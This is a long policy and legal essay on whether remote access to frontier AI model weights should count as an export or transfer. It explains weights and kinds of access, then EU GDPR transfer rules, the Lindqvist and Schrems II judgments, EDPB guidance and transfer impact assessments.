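# Whether remote access to frontier model weights should count as a transfer

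## Model weights, API access and the legal idea of a transfer

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, run them on servers that people in many countries can reach over a network. Most of those people send questions and read answers, but a few have accounts that would let them copy the model itself. Under European data protection law, personal data can count as transferred to another country once someone there can view it, even if the file never leaves its server. Governments that want to control foreign access to AI models could adopt a similar rule. Whether it would work depends first on what a model consists of and what a person abroad can do with each kind of access.

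### What weights are and how a model runs

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a relatively small amount of code for combining them. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous quantity of text and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. The final weights hold everything the model has learned. California's frontier AI statute, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

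The code sets out the architecture, the fixed plan of which numbers multiply which. RUSI (2026), the British defence think tank, calls the architecture and weights together the "model", and uses "system" only for something larger that includes the model, such as a chat service. The service's input filters, usage logs and account checks are separate software, so copying the weights does not copy them.

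Running a model, which engineers call inference, is repeated arithmetic. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them into numbers and passes the numbers through the model's layers, where the weights transform them. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Any computer with the weights, the architecture and enough processing power can run the model without the developer's involvement, wherever the computer is and whoever owns it.

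The US research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on weights because stealing them spares a thief the expense of training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights would need only the architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). These figures are more than two years old, but running a model already cost far less than training one. Only the size of the weights helps the defender. RAND put frontier models in the range of terabytes, so a copy takes time to move, and a developer that monitors its outgoing traffic has some chance of noticing.

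A developer has very little control over a copy of its model's weights once the copy has left its systems. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, wrote in 2024 that a company that publishes its weights can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and cannot withdraw access. Users can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Taking the file off a download site achieves little, because people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over a file-sharing network that no single party controls. OpenAI accepts in the model card for *gpt-oss*, a family of models with published weights, that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access. A leak has the same effect without the developer's consent. RAND counted at least one, arguably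 two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

### Six kinds of access from abroad

The table puts the ways of reaching a model in rough order of how much the user gets.

| Kind of access | Where the weights sit | Can the user take a copy? | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or API use | Developer's servers | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Developer's servers | No | Yes |
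| White-box access | Usually the developer's servers | Depends on the interface | Yes, unless a copy has left |
| Administrator rights on the servers | Developer's or cloud company's servers | Yes, unless other controls prevent it | Yes, unless a copy has left |
| Copy hosted abroad | A data centre in the other country | The host may be able to | With the host's cooperation |
| Downloaded copy | User's own machines | Already has one | No |

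An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. With API access, the user's prompt travels to the developer's servers and only the answer comes back. A chat window works the same way. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said that the weights of its proprietary models stayed with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and that others used the most capable models through the API.

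API users do not all get the same kind of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists variants that a developer can offer to outside testers, including a model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests and one with the safety filters switched off. If the API returns the probability of each token, a user can also infer details of the model's internals, such as its size. A competitor with enough ordinary answers can train an imitation of the model on them, a practice known as distillation.

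Fine-tuning through an API is an intermediate case. The customer uploads examples, the developer's servers carry out the extra training, and the customer then sends prompts to the altered model without getting access to its weights. Users can remove some safeguards this way too, as the NTIA noted, but the developer keeps the altered model and can delete it.

White-box access lets an outsider record a model's internal computations. These include activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input, and gradients, which measure how a result would shift if a number inside the model changed slightly. Testers want this data because questions and answers alone can miss dangerous abilities that the model does not normally display.

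The term "white-box access" has no settled meaning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it as full access to a model, including weights that the user can copy. The paper uses "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the user can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Charnock and colleagues apply "white-box" to work with activations and gradients even where an API keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. The two papers also classify fine-tuning differently. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends a shared set of terms. A legal test would certainly need one, since a statute that regulated "white-box access" without defining it would not settle whether the user can copy the model. For legal purposes, the more useful sense is access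 to the model's internals, usually without permission to copy the model.

Charnock and colleagues warn that even that version can leak, because activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model, possibly down to its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes limiting this risk with protected hardware, an interface that exposes analytical signals but no raw parameters, and controls on the release of results. Developers have meanwhile begun to give outsiders deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors and described a secure on-site environment for their work. An assessor who travels to such a site raises a different legal question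 from one who logs in remotely.

Administrator rights give broader access, normally allowing the holder to read, copy or replace any file on the machine. Few people who work with a model need this, and RAND recommended copy-resistant interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to extract them all. Where a developer has not built such interfaces, the people who maintain its servers have access to the weights.

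When a developer, or a cloud company working for it, hosts a copy of the weights in a foreign data centre, the file itself crosses the border. The purpose is typically to serve nearby customers, who still see only an API. However, the host's staff may be able to reach the file, and so may a government with power over the building. The ranking is least reliable here, because a well-encrypted copy in a foreign data centre may give people there less access to the weights than an administrator's password gives a remote engineer.

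### Why laws need a triggering event

A law that restricts what leaves a country must define what counts as leaving. This is easy for physical goods such as a crate of machine parts. Officials can inspect the crate and punish the sender, but they can do little about the recipient once the crate is gone. Legislators therefore place the duty on the sender, just before departure. EU data protection law calls the event a transfer, and US trade law calls it an export. In both, the event determines who must act and by when. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that a licence requirement under the US rules applies to a kind of transaction. Someone breaches it by sending a sensitive item without the licence, not by owning the item.

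Networks complicate this picture because information can become available in a second country without leaving the first. Somebody then has to decide whether a transfer occurs when the file moves, when its contents are disclosed, or as soon as someone could access them. California's statute is not about borders, but its definition of "deploy" shows how much the wording matters. A developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so selling API access and handing over the weights both count as deployment. Making the model available mainly for evaluation does not count, even if the tester has far deeper access than any customer.

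The word "transfer" tends to blur the question of whether an event counts (the trigger) with the question of what the parties must then do (the duties). Under EU data protection law, a company making a transfer must usually sign contract terms with the recipient, assess the destination's law in writing and perhaps encrypt the data. It may then send the data. These steps aren't required if the European Commission has already approved the destination. Under export control, the company may have to apply for a licence, which the government may refuse. Someone could therefore think that the EU trigger picks out the right cases of foreign access to weights but that the EU duties are much too weak for them. Someone else could just as coherently think the trigger is so broad that only light duties would be bearable.

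### Data protection and export control

EU data protection law rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person, and independent authorities and courts enforce those rights. The transfer rules are meant to prevent harm to the people the data describes. They exist so that a company cannot remove the GDPR's protection by sending data to a country with weaker law or by giving someone there access to it. The rules cover mailing lists as well as medical records, and the company itself usually makes the first judgment about whether a transfer may go ahead. Whether model weights can contain personal data is disputed, but the transfer rule could be borrowed for weights either way.

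Export control protects the security of the exporting state. In the United States, the main rules for commercial items are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under a 2018 statute. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these rules cover intangible technology as well as goods. They can also depend on nationality as well as place, so releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as a "deemed export". Because the concern is what the recipient could do to others, the rules vary with the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

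Frontier weights fit the purpose of export control, since the danger lies in what a holder could do with them. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for the US rules. It is much less certain that the rules cover remote use of a running model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Claude models, which Rozenshtein describes as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. EU data protection law has a different purpose, but it is a useful comparison because it has a developed answer to the question of remote access.

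### An engineer opens a session

Suppose a developer keeps a frontier model's weights on a server in Ireland. An engineer in India, who works for a separate maintenance contractor, opens a remote session with administrator rights, restarts a failed process and logs off ten minutes later. The screen showed file names, file sizes and error messages, but not the weights, which are billions of numbers that would have meant nothing to the engineer. No file moved, so in the everyday sense of the word, nothing was transferred to India.

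But the engineer could also have started copying the weights during the same session. Unless another control stopped the copying, a two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the law applies only once a copy has left, it may apply too late to get the file back. Treating the ability to copy as a transfer, however, will also cover routine repairs by contractors abroad, nearly all of which are harmless.

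The comparison with personal data does not settle the matter either, because reading a medical record on a screen reveals the secret, while looking at weights reveals almost nothing. A person has to use the weights to gain anything, but can do so without taking them away. With administrator rights, the engineer could have run the model where it was stored, bypassed the filters that ordinary users face, and taken away only the answers.

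## When viewing personal data from abroad counts as a transfer

Chapter V of the GDPR applies to any transfer of personal data to "third countries", meaning countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but the GDPR does not define "transfer". The rule that showing data to someone abroad can be a transfer comes from guidance by European regulators, and the oldest judgment on the subject seems at first to contradict it.

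### The Lindqvist judgment

In late 1998, Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in the Swedish parish of Alseda, made some web pages at home to give parishioners preparing for confirmation the information they needed. The pages also described 18 of her colleagues, with their hobbies, some telephone numbers and the news that one of them had hurt her foot and was working part-time. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor (about €450), partly for transferring personal data to other countries without permission. She appealed, and the appeal court asked the EU's highest court whether uploading personal data to a page that people abroad can open is a transfer under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR has since replaced. It also asked whether it would matter if nobody abroad had opened the page.

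The governments that took part disagreed about what "transfer" meant. Sweden and the European Commission thought the upload was a transfer as soon as people abroad could reach the page, even if none of them ever did. The UK distinguished transferring data from making it accessible, and thought a transfer had to send data from one person and place to another. The Dutch government thought the sender had to intend the data to go to another country.

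In *Criminal proceedings against Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), the European Court of Justice held that Lindqvist had not transferred personal data abroad by uploading it to her web pages. The pages were not sent to anyone automatically. Readers had to fetch them, and the data then came from the hosting company's computers, not directly from her. The court also noted that the directive's chapter on transfers didn't mention the internet, so it would not presume that legislators had meant to cover an upload by someone in her position. Finally, the court reasoned that if such uploads counted as transfers, posting a page that anyone can open would be a transfer to every country with internet access. If the Commission then found that even one of those countries protected data inadequately, member states would have to stop people putting any personal data online.

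The ruling is narrower than it looks, because the court considered only what Lindqvist did, not what hosting companies do. Having decided that the upload was not a transfer, it did not examine whether anyone abroad had visited the page. The argument from consequences also applies only weakly to a private database, since a hospital that gives one foreign contractor a password makes its records available in one more country rather than in every country. The technical argument applies better, because a contractor who logs in fetches the data much as a website visitor does.

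The case's age is another reason for caution. Kuner, a law professor in Brussels, points out in *Comments on the EDPB Guidelines 05/2021* that the court decided it in 2003, before the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding in 2009. The court has since relied on the Charter to require a high level of protection for data that leaves the EU. Kuner would base any definition of a transfer on that requirement rather than on the earlier case, which was about a website.

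### Three criteria and no server

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. It published draft guidance on transfers for comment in November 2021 and adopted a final version in February 2023. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) acknowledges that the missing definition of a transfer causes legal uncertainty and that there is little case law to resolve it. Rüdiger and Adelberg, of the law firm DLA Piper, note that the guidelines are not legally binding. Companies follow them anyway, since they show how the authorities that can impose fines read the law. In September 2026 the EDPB still listed the 2023 text as final on its website.

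The criteria rely on two terms from the GDPR. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll company does for an employer. According to the EDPB, a transfer takes place when all of the following are true:

1. The GDPR applies to what a controller or processor, the exporter, is doing with the data.
2. The exporter sends the data to a different controller or processor, the importer, or makes it available to the importer in some other way.
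3. The importer is in a third country, even if the GDPR already applies to it, or is an international organisation.

These conditions concern the organisations, not where the data sits, which leads to some odd results. For example, an online clothing shop may have no presence in the EU but sell to customers there, so the GDPR covers those sales. If the shop hires a contractor outside the EEA to process the orders, the EDPB treats the hand-over as a transfer, even though the data may never have been on a European server.

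Returning data to the country it came from also counts as a transfer. For example, a foreign company sends its customer records to a European processor, which then sends them back. CEDPO, a confederation of data protection officers' associations, objected that the processor would have to assess the law of the company's country, and might have to refuse to return the client's own records if it found that law inadequate. The EDPB kept the example in the final version.

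### Who is looking

In the EDPB's examples, whether viewing data from abroad counts as a transfer depends largely on who the viewer works for. George, an employee of a Polish company, takes his laptop on a business trip outside the EEA and opens the company's database to finish a memo. The EDPB does not count this as a transfer, because George is part of the company and the data has not gone to anyone else. It would be a transfer if he passed some of the data to another company while he was there.

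In a second example, the people viewing the data work for an outside firm, Company Z, which is based in a third country and logs in to data on European servers to provide support to companies in the EU. This remote access does result in transfers, even if the support staff only see the data on a screen while they fix a fault. Their session could be technically identical to George's, with the same records, the same country and the same kind of connection.

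The final guidelines are more explicit than the draft about viewing data on a screen. The unsigned *Response EDPB consultation on Guidelines 05/2021* had asked the EDPB to repeat its earlier statements that remote access for support or administration is a transfer, and to state clearly that an employee can take a laptop abroad without making one. The final version includes both points.

Companies in the same group can count as separate parties. An Irish subsidiary that sends its staff records to a foreign parent for a central personnel database makes a transfer, because the subsidiary is the controller and the parent is its processor. Branches are harder to classify because a branch is part of the same legal person as its head office. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2022), a think tank funded by a law firm and the think tank's corporate members, asked how a company could sign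 a contract with its own branch. None of the twelve examples in the final guidelines involves a branch. By the reasoning in George's case, a branch's staff would also seem to be part of the company, no matter how many work abroad or for how long.

Contract workers may be self-employed or work for an agency, yet use the client's computers and follow its instructions all day. CEDPO asked whether a foreign importer that uses them makes a further transfer. The guidelines have no example of this either, and advise only in general terms to look at each party's actual role. A company may therefore have to start with its employment contracts to find out whether its support desk abroad receives transfers.

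People who send their own data abroad do not make a transfer under the GDPR. When Maria, who lives in Italy, types her name and address into the website of a foreign clothing shop, the EDPB finds no exporter and no transfer, because Maria is not a controller or processor of her data. The shop must still follow the rest of the GDPR because it targets EU customers. If Maria books a room in New York on the website of a hotel that does not target Europeans, the GDPR does not apply. If she books through a European travel agency, the agency makes a transfer when it passes the booking to the hotel.

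This exclusion drew some of the sharpest criticism. Kuner argued that the shop should count as the exporter because it built the form and arranged for the answers to arrive abroad, and that otherwise no organisation would be answerable for that step. Drechsler and Yakovleva, in *Contribution to the public consultation on the Guidelines 05/2021*, warned that multinationals would have a reason to collect data directly from abroad instead of through their European offices. But they also saw a drawback in applying Chapter V here, because a foreign company would need one legal ground to collect the data and another to transfer it, while a European competitor would need only the first. The EDPB kept the exclusion, but it does not cover data that a site discloses through cookies, which the EDPB treats as coming from the site's operator rather than the visitor.

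### Making data available

The remote-access rule depends mainly on the phrase "makes available". The EDPB gives as examples creating an account, giving an existing account new access rights, accepting a request for remote access, embedding a hard drive, and submitting the password to a file. Each is an act by the exporter, and none includes the importer opening the file.

If a clinic in Germany creates an account for a support firm in Chile on Monday and deletes it on Friday without the firm ever logging in, the examples, read literally, mean that the clinic made a transfer on Monday. *Updated EU data transfers guidance*, a law firm briefing on JD Supra, tentatively reads them this way, saying that enabling access seems to be equivalent to disclosure even if no access ever takes place. The EDPB does not say this outright, and its sentence about screens describes access that someone is actually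 using.

The literal reading still seems better. Under the GDPR a transfer may take place only if the conditions of Chapter V are met, so the safeguards have to be ready beforehand. The clinic cannot know when the firm will first log in, so in practice it must have them ready before it creates the account, whichever reading is right. The choice of reading matters mainly when the clinic did not prepare the safeguards. If unused access counts as a transfer, the clinic broke Chapter V on Monday. Otherwise, the authority would have to rely on the GDPR's general security duties.

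The unsigned *Comments on public consultation version of Guidelines 5/2021* sets out the fullest case against counting unused access. In ordinary language, the recipient of a transfer gains control of something, so a parcel still on the sender's shelf has not been transferred. Until someone abroad opens the data, and so copies it to their own machine, the supposed exporter keeps full control and can withdraw the offer of access. On this view, Chapter V is meant to protect data after it has gone abroad, and in this case none has. Article 32 of the GDPR already requires organisations to guard against unauthorised disclosure, so a wider definition would add little protection. The EDPB did not adopt the suggestion, but kept the phrase and added the list of examples.

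Another open question is whether the exporter has to know or intend that someone abroad will get access. Drechsler and Yakovleva raised it because, unlike the GDPR, the regulation that governs Europol, the EU's police agency, defines a transfer. Under that definition, the sender must actively make the data available to a limited number of identified parties, knowing or intending that the recipient will have access. They doubted that the GDPR requires intent, and the EDPB's criteria do not mention it. Under the Europol definition, the clinic's unused account would count as a transfer, but Lindqvist's website would not, because its readers were neither limited in number nor identified. A break-in by a foreign hacker would not count either.

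Some people abroad who have no account might still be able to force someone in Europe to give them the data. In a reply headed *EDBP Public consultation*, one respondent asked whether it counts as a transfer if a US company could in theory reach data on a server that belongs to its EU subsidiary. The EDPB answers in the final version with the example of a Danish company that hires an EU processor with a foreign parent. Nobody outside the EU has access, but foreign law may allow authorities to demand the data from the processor. Hiring this processor is not a transfer, but if the processor later obeys such a demand, that disclosure is a transfer. The Danish company must consider this risk before signing and may have to choose another processor.

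Germany's data protection authorities had reached a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier. According to JD Supra's *DSK publishes decision on access*, they held that the mere possibility of an order from a foreign parent company or authority is not a transfer, but can make a processor unsuitable unless the processor takes adequate precautions. The EU General Court's *Bindl v Commission* (2025) concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions. A visitor to a Commission website complained that his data had gone to Amazon's European cloud company, which might have to pass it to US authorities. The court did not accept that this risk amounted to a transfer, according to Mondaq's *EU court orders damages for the unlawful transfer of personal data*. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit against European Commission for alleged personal data transfers to third countries* lists the case as under appeal,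 so the point is not quite settled.

Whether there is a transfer therefore seems to depend on whether someone outside the EU has been given access. A foreign parent company's legal power to demand a password is not a transfer, but giving it a working password probably is, even if nobody uses it. The Danish example relies on the stated fact that nobody outside the EU has access, and many corporate groups could not truthfully say that about their own systems.

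### The case for the rule

The EDPB explains its purpose but does not present a full argument for counting a view as a transfer. One can put the argument together like this:

1. Chapter V exists so that personal data does not lose its protection when it goes abroad.
2. Data is at greater risk abroad because of who has it there. Their government can demand it from them, and European authorities and courts have trouble reaching them.
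3. Someone who reads a record on a screen has the information, wherever the file is.
4. So a record that people abroad can read needs the protection of Chapter V just as a copy abroad does.

The EDPB states the first two points more or less directly. It mentions excessive government access, conflicting laws and the difficulty of enforcing the GDPR or getting redress against an organisation outside the EEA, all of which depend on where the importer is. The third point is common sense, since a support worker can still remember a patient's diagnosis after closing the session.

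There is also a practical argument for counting remote access as a transfer. If only the location of the file mattered, a company could avoid Chapter V by keeping its database in Dublin and giving logins to contractors outside the EEA, who could do the same work as if they had been sent a copy.

The argument is weaker on the amount of data disclosed. A support worker who sees twenty records can reveal only those twenty, while a firm with a copy of the database can reveal all of them. That is a reason to ask for lighter safeguards when access is limited, but the twenty people's data has still been disclosed. The argument also does not cover the clinic's unused account, because nobody has read anything through it. Covering that case requires the further premise that the law should act before a disclosure because it cannot reverse one. I think most of the disagreement over the phrase "makes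 available" is about this premise.

### The objections

Zsolt Bártfai, who signed *Comments on the draft Guidelines 05/2021 of the European Data Protection Board*, thought the rule contradicted *Lindqvist*. The 2021 draft had presented its criteria as drawing on that judgment, but he read the judgment to mean that a processor abroad who works through remote access to a controller's site does not receive a transfer. His reading goes too far, given how much of the case depended on publication to the whole world. But the judgment doesn't support the draft's criteria either, and the EDPB seems to have noticed. The final version cites *Lindqvist* only as an example of the limited case law, for the points that a transfer is a processing operation and that publishing on an EU-hosted website is not a transfer.

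Industry groups complained more about duplication, since Chapter V would apply even when the importer already had to follow the GDPR. The IRSG, which represents the UK financial and professional services industry, saw no discernible benefit for the people concerned, only more work for the exporter and the importer. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership feared that too many layers of requirements would lead companies to adopt contract clauses blindly, just to complete the paperwork. The EDPB still held that Chapter V should apply, because an importer in a third country may be bound by the GDPR and still receive a lawful order from its own government to hand over the data. *The Long-Arm of the GDPR and its Inherent Weakness*, an academic paper on the guidelines, also argues that extending a protective law to another country does not guarantee equivalent protection there. The EDPB did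 accept that contracts for these importers should deal with the risks of the foreign location and not repeat the whole GDPR.

George's business trip is the harder case for the EDPB. While he is abroad, the local police can seize his laptop or order him to unlock it. If Chapter V exists because of foreign governments and distant courts, it is not obvious why it should cover a contractor's access but not his. The EDPB's reason is that Chapter V relies largely on contracts between two organisations, and a company cannot usefully contract with itself. The company also remains directly answerable in Europe for what its employees do.

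The EDPB accepts that the trip can be risky. The company must still consider the destination's laws under its general duties, and may conclude that employees cannot take laptops to certain countries, or even that the work there would be unlawful. This addresses the risk but makes the rule less clear. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership asked whether companies would now have to assess risk separately for things that were not transfers, and whether they could still rely on the Commission's approval of a country's laws. The EDPB confirmed in a footnote to the final text that such approval is relevant, but how detailed the assessment must be remains unclear. Rüdiger and Adelberg think the risk is too abstract to justify the same duties as a real transfer.

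Bártfai argued that the EDPB had not decided whether the rule follows territory or jurisdiction. A territorial rule would depend on whether the data had left Europe, and a jurisdictional one on whose law could reach the people who had it. The final guidelines mix the two. Under them, the server's location is irrelevant when a foreign contractor logs in, but the importer's geographical location matters even when the GDPR applies to the importer. This leaves some questions open. The *Response EDPB consultation on Guidelines 05/2021* asked what happens when data goes to a Canadian company's servers in the United States, and called for a plain statement that physical location is irrelevant, but the final text does not include one.

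### China's version

China has a similar rule that is clearer about unused access. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issues a guide for companies that need its approval to send data abroad. The second edition, from March 2024, treats data as going abroad when it remains in China but organisations or individuals outside the country can query, retrieve, download or export it. The word "can" means that being able to view the data is enough, which the EDPB only implies. Besides personal data, the Chinese rule covers "important data", a category for information whose leak or misuse could endanger national security or the economy. A company needs the regulator's approval before it gives anyone abroad access to important data.

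## What a transfer impact assessment must show

The GDPR requires an exporter to have a legal basis for a transfer and often to write a transfer impact assessment, which examines whether the destination's law and practice would defeat the agreed safeguards. Unlike China's rule on important data, it does not usually require a regulator's approval. Under the remote-access rule, the exporter has the same duties even when a support firm abroad merely has a login, so the rule's burden depends largely on what the assessment has to show.

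### The legal routes

An exporter looks first for an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission recognises that a country, or a region or industry within it, protects personal data adequately. If one exists, the exporter can send the data or open the account without special safeguards, and need only check that the decision stays in force. Kuner explains in Verfassungsblog (2020) that adequacy decisions come first because the Commission investigates a country's whole legal system, in more depth than the parties to a single transfer can.

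Most countries have no adequacy decision from the European Commission, so exporters must supply the safeguards themselves. They can use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that bind the importer to protect the data. A corporate group can instead adopt binding corporate rules for transfers among its own companies. The GDPR also allows codes of conduct, certification and individually drafted contracts.

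Article 49 of the GDPR contains exceptions for specific situations, such as passing on a hotel booking that the traveller asked for. European regulators read these exceptions narrowly so that they do not become the normal way to transfer data. A support desk that logs in every day is very unlikely to be able to rely on them.

### What *Schrems II* added

In June 2013 Maximillian Schrems complained to Ireland's data protection authority that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States, where the law did not protect it adequately from surveillance. The dispute led to two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In 2015 the court struck down Safe Harbour, the adequacy decision then in force for the United States. In 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, in *Case C-311/18*, known as *Schrems II*. It held in particular that surveillance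 under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA 702), which obliges certain communications companies to hand over data to intelligence agencies, went beyond what was strictly necessary.

*Schrems II* left the standard contractual clauses valid but made them harder to use. Because the clauses bind only the parties that sign them, and not foreign intelligence services, the court required exporters to check, case by case, whether the destination's law would let the importer comply with them. If it would not, the exporter must add further protections, called supplementary measures. If no measure is good enough, the exporter must stop the transfer.

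The court requires protection abroad to be essentially equivalent to the EU's, which means matching it in substance but not necessarily being identical. According to the European Parliament's *The CJEU judgment in the Schrems II case*, exporters must measure that protection against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as well as the GDPR. Kuner notes in Verfassungsblog that the standard covers contractual safeguards as well as adequacy decisions. As a result, a small company that hires a foreign contractor may have to assess another state's surveillance law.

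### The six steps

The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021) set out a procedure for applying the judgment. The exporter first maps its transfers. The map must include storage on foreign cloud servers, remote access for support, and onward transfers to any subcontractors the importer uses. The exporter also checks that it is transferring no more data than the purpose requires. For remote access, this means checking what the person logging in needs to see.

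In the second step, the exporter chooses a legal route. If an adequacy decision or one of the exceptions applies, it can skip the assessment of foreign law. Otherwise, it chooses a tool such as the standard clauses and proceeds to that assessment.

In the third step, the assessment itself, the exporter examines whether anything in the destination's law or its authorities' practices could stop the importer from honouring the clauses. The exporter assesses the particular transfer, not the country as a whole. Relevant facts include the purpose, the industry, the kind of data and its format, and whether the importer will store the data or only view it remotely, so the lack of a copy abroad can affect the result.

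A state's power to demand data does not rule out a transfer. The EDPB asks whether the power respects the essence of fundamental rights, whether it goes no further than is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and whether the people concerned have an effective remedy. The exporter must add measures or stop the transfer if the law looks acceptable but the authorities ignore it, or if there is no relevant law and the authorities' practices are incompatible with the clauses.

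When the law itself is the problem and covers, or might cover, the importer or the data, the exporter can again add measures or stop. It can also go ahead without extra measures if it has "no reason to believe" that the authorities will apply the law to its importer or its data. It must show this in a detailed report endorsed by its legal representative. The exporter can use an importer's statement that it has never received a demand from the authorities only if local law allows companies to reveal such demands. Other evidence, such as court cases, oversight reports or the experience of similar companies, must also support the statement.

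In the fourth step the exporter looks for supplementary measures. These may be contractual, such as a promise to challenge every demand in court, or organisational, such as internal rules for handling demands. Neither kind binds a foreign government, so the EDPB thinks they will generally not be enough without technical measures that make the data useless to the authorities. If the exporter finds nothing effective, it must not start the transfer. If the transfer has already started, the exporter must stop it and have the importer return or destroy the data.

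The fifth step covers formalities. An exporter can add measures to the standard clauses without asking a regulator, provided the measures do not contradict the clauses, but it needs authorisation to change the clauses themselves. The last step is to review the assessment at suitable intervals and be ready to suspend the transfer promptly if the importer breaks its commitments or the measures stop working.

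### Seven use cases

The EDPB applies the fourth step to seven use cases. In each, the exporter needs extra protection against the authorities of the importer's country.

| Use case | What the importer does | Effective technical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Backup | Stores data without reading it | Encryption, with the keys in Europe |
| 2. Research | Analyses records without knowing whose they are | Pseudonymisation |
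| 3. Transit | Receives data over lines the authorities can tap | Encryption on the way |
| 4. Protected recipient | Reads data that local law shields from the authorities | Encryption until it reaches the recipient |
| 5. Split processing | Works on a part that reveals nothing by itself | Splitting the data between countries |
| 6. Cloud services and support | Processes readable data for the exporter | None found |
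| 7. Shared business purposes | Uses readable data, for instance by remote access | None found |

Encryption protects a backup only if the exporter encrypts the data before sending it and keeps the keys, or leaves them with someone it trusts in the EEA or in a country with equivalent protection. The encryption must also be strong enough to withstand attacks by the destination's government, given its resources, for as long as the data is sensitive, because an agency could store encrypted files today and wait for computers that can break them.

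Pseudonymisation replaces the details that identify people, while the information that links the records back to them stays in Europe. Removing names is often not enough, because when and where someone used an online service may identify them. The exporter must establish that the foreign authorities could not identify anyone even by combining the records with information they probably already hold.

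In split processing, companies in different countries each receive part of the data. They may process it together using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that computes a result without revealing any participant's data to the others. This protection would fail if the countries' authorities pooled what they obtained, so the exporter must have no evidence that they cooperate in this way.

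In the accepted cases, the protected recipient is the only importer who reads identifiable data where the authorities might otherwise demand it. This could be a doctor or lawyer whose professional secrecy the state respects. The exemption from such demands must also cover passwords and decryption keys, or the authorities could use them to access the data.

The last two use cases have no such exemption. Encryption can protect data in transit and on disk, but anyone who has to read the data must be able to decrypt it, and the authorities can order that person to hand over the readable version. Under FISA 702, the duty may extend to the keys. A parent company that logs in to its European subsidiary's personnel system has the same problem, because its government can order it to find and extract records even if the server is in Europe. Model weights raise a similar problem, since a computer ordinarily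 has to decrypt them to run the model.

The EDPB says it is "incapable of envisioning" an effective technical measure in either case, though it does not rule out that future technology will provide one for cloud services. This does not ban all remote access to readable data, because both use cases assume that the third step has found a problematic law that applies to the transfer in practice. Much of the criticism of the use cases concerned the November 2020 draft, which did not clearly include this condition.

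### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a payroll company in Antwerp hires a support firm in a country without an adequacy decision. The firm will store nightly backups, and its engineers will log in to the live pay records in Antwerp to trace faults.

The company lists the backups and the logins as separate transfers. It finds that the engineers do not need to see bank details, so it hides those from them. The company signs the standard contractual clauses rather than relying on an exception, because the engineers will log in every week.

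The payroll company then asks a local lawyer about the destination's law. A security statute lets a ministry demand data from any "communications provider" without a judge's approval, and people abroad cannot challenge the demand. This falls well short of essential equivalence. The statute does not define "communications provider", and it may cover the support firm, which runs a messaging service for its clients. The firm says it has never received a demand, but the payroll company cannot use that statement as evidence because the statute forbids companies to discuss demands. The payroll company also finds no court cases or oversight reports, and therefore cannot show that it has no reason to expect a demand.

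The company can easily protect the backups by encrypting them in Antwerp and keeping the keys there. No technical measure can protect the records when the engineers log in, because the engineers have to read them. The company therefore decides to give the engineers a separate database with pseudonyms, rounded salaries and no start dates, after checking that the remaining details would not identify anyone. Its own staff in Antwerp deal with faults that appear only in the real records.

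These measures don't contradict the clauses, so the company needs no authorisation. It plans a yearly review and makes sure it can close the engineers' accounts the same day if the law changes or the firm breaks the contract.

The result could have been different if companies had been free to discuss demands and reliable oversight reports had shown that the ministry used the statute only against telephone networks. The company could then have documented this and given the engineers access to the live records, and the evidence about official practice would have mattered more than any of the technical measures.

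### Does a small risk count?

In its 2020 draft, the EDPB told exporters not to rely on "subjective factors such as the likelihood" of access by the authorities. When it published the final version, it removed that phrase and added the option of showing that a problematic law would not apply in practice. Earlier the same month, the Commission had published new standard clauses that let companies consider past demands for access, or the absence of any, alongside other objective evidence. A law firm concluded in a briefing on JD Supra that the final Recommendations introduced a risk-based approach.

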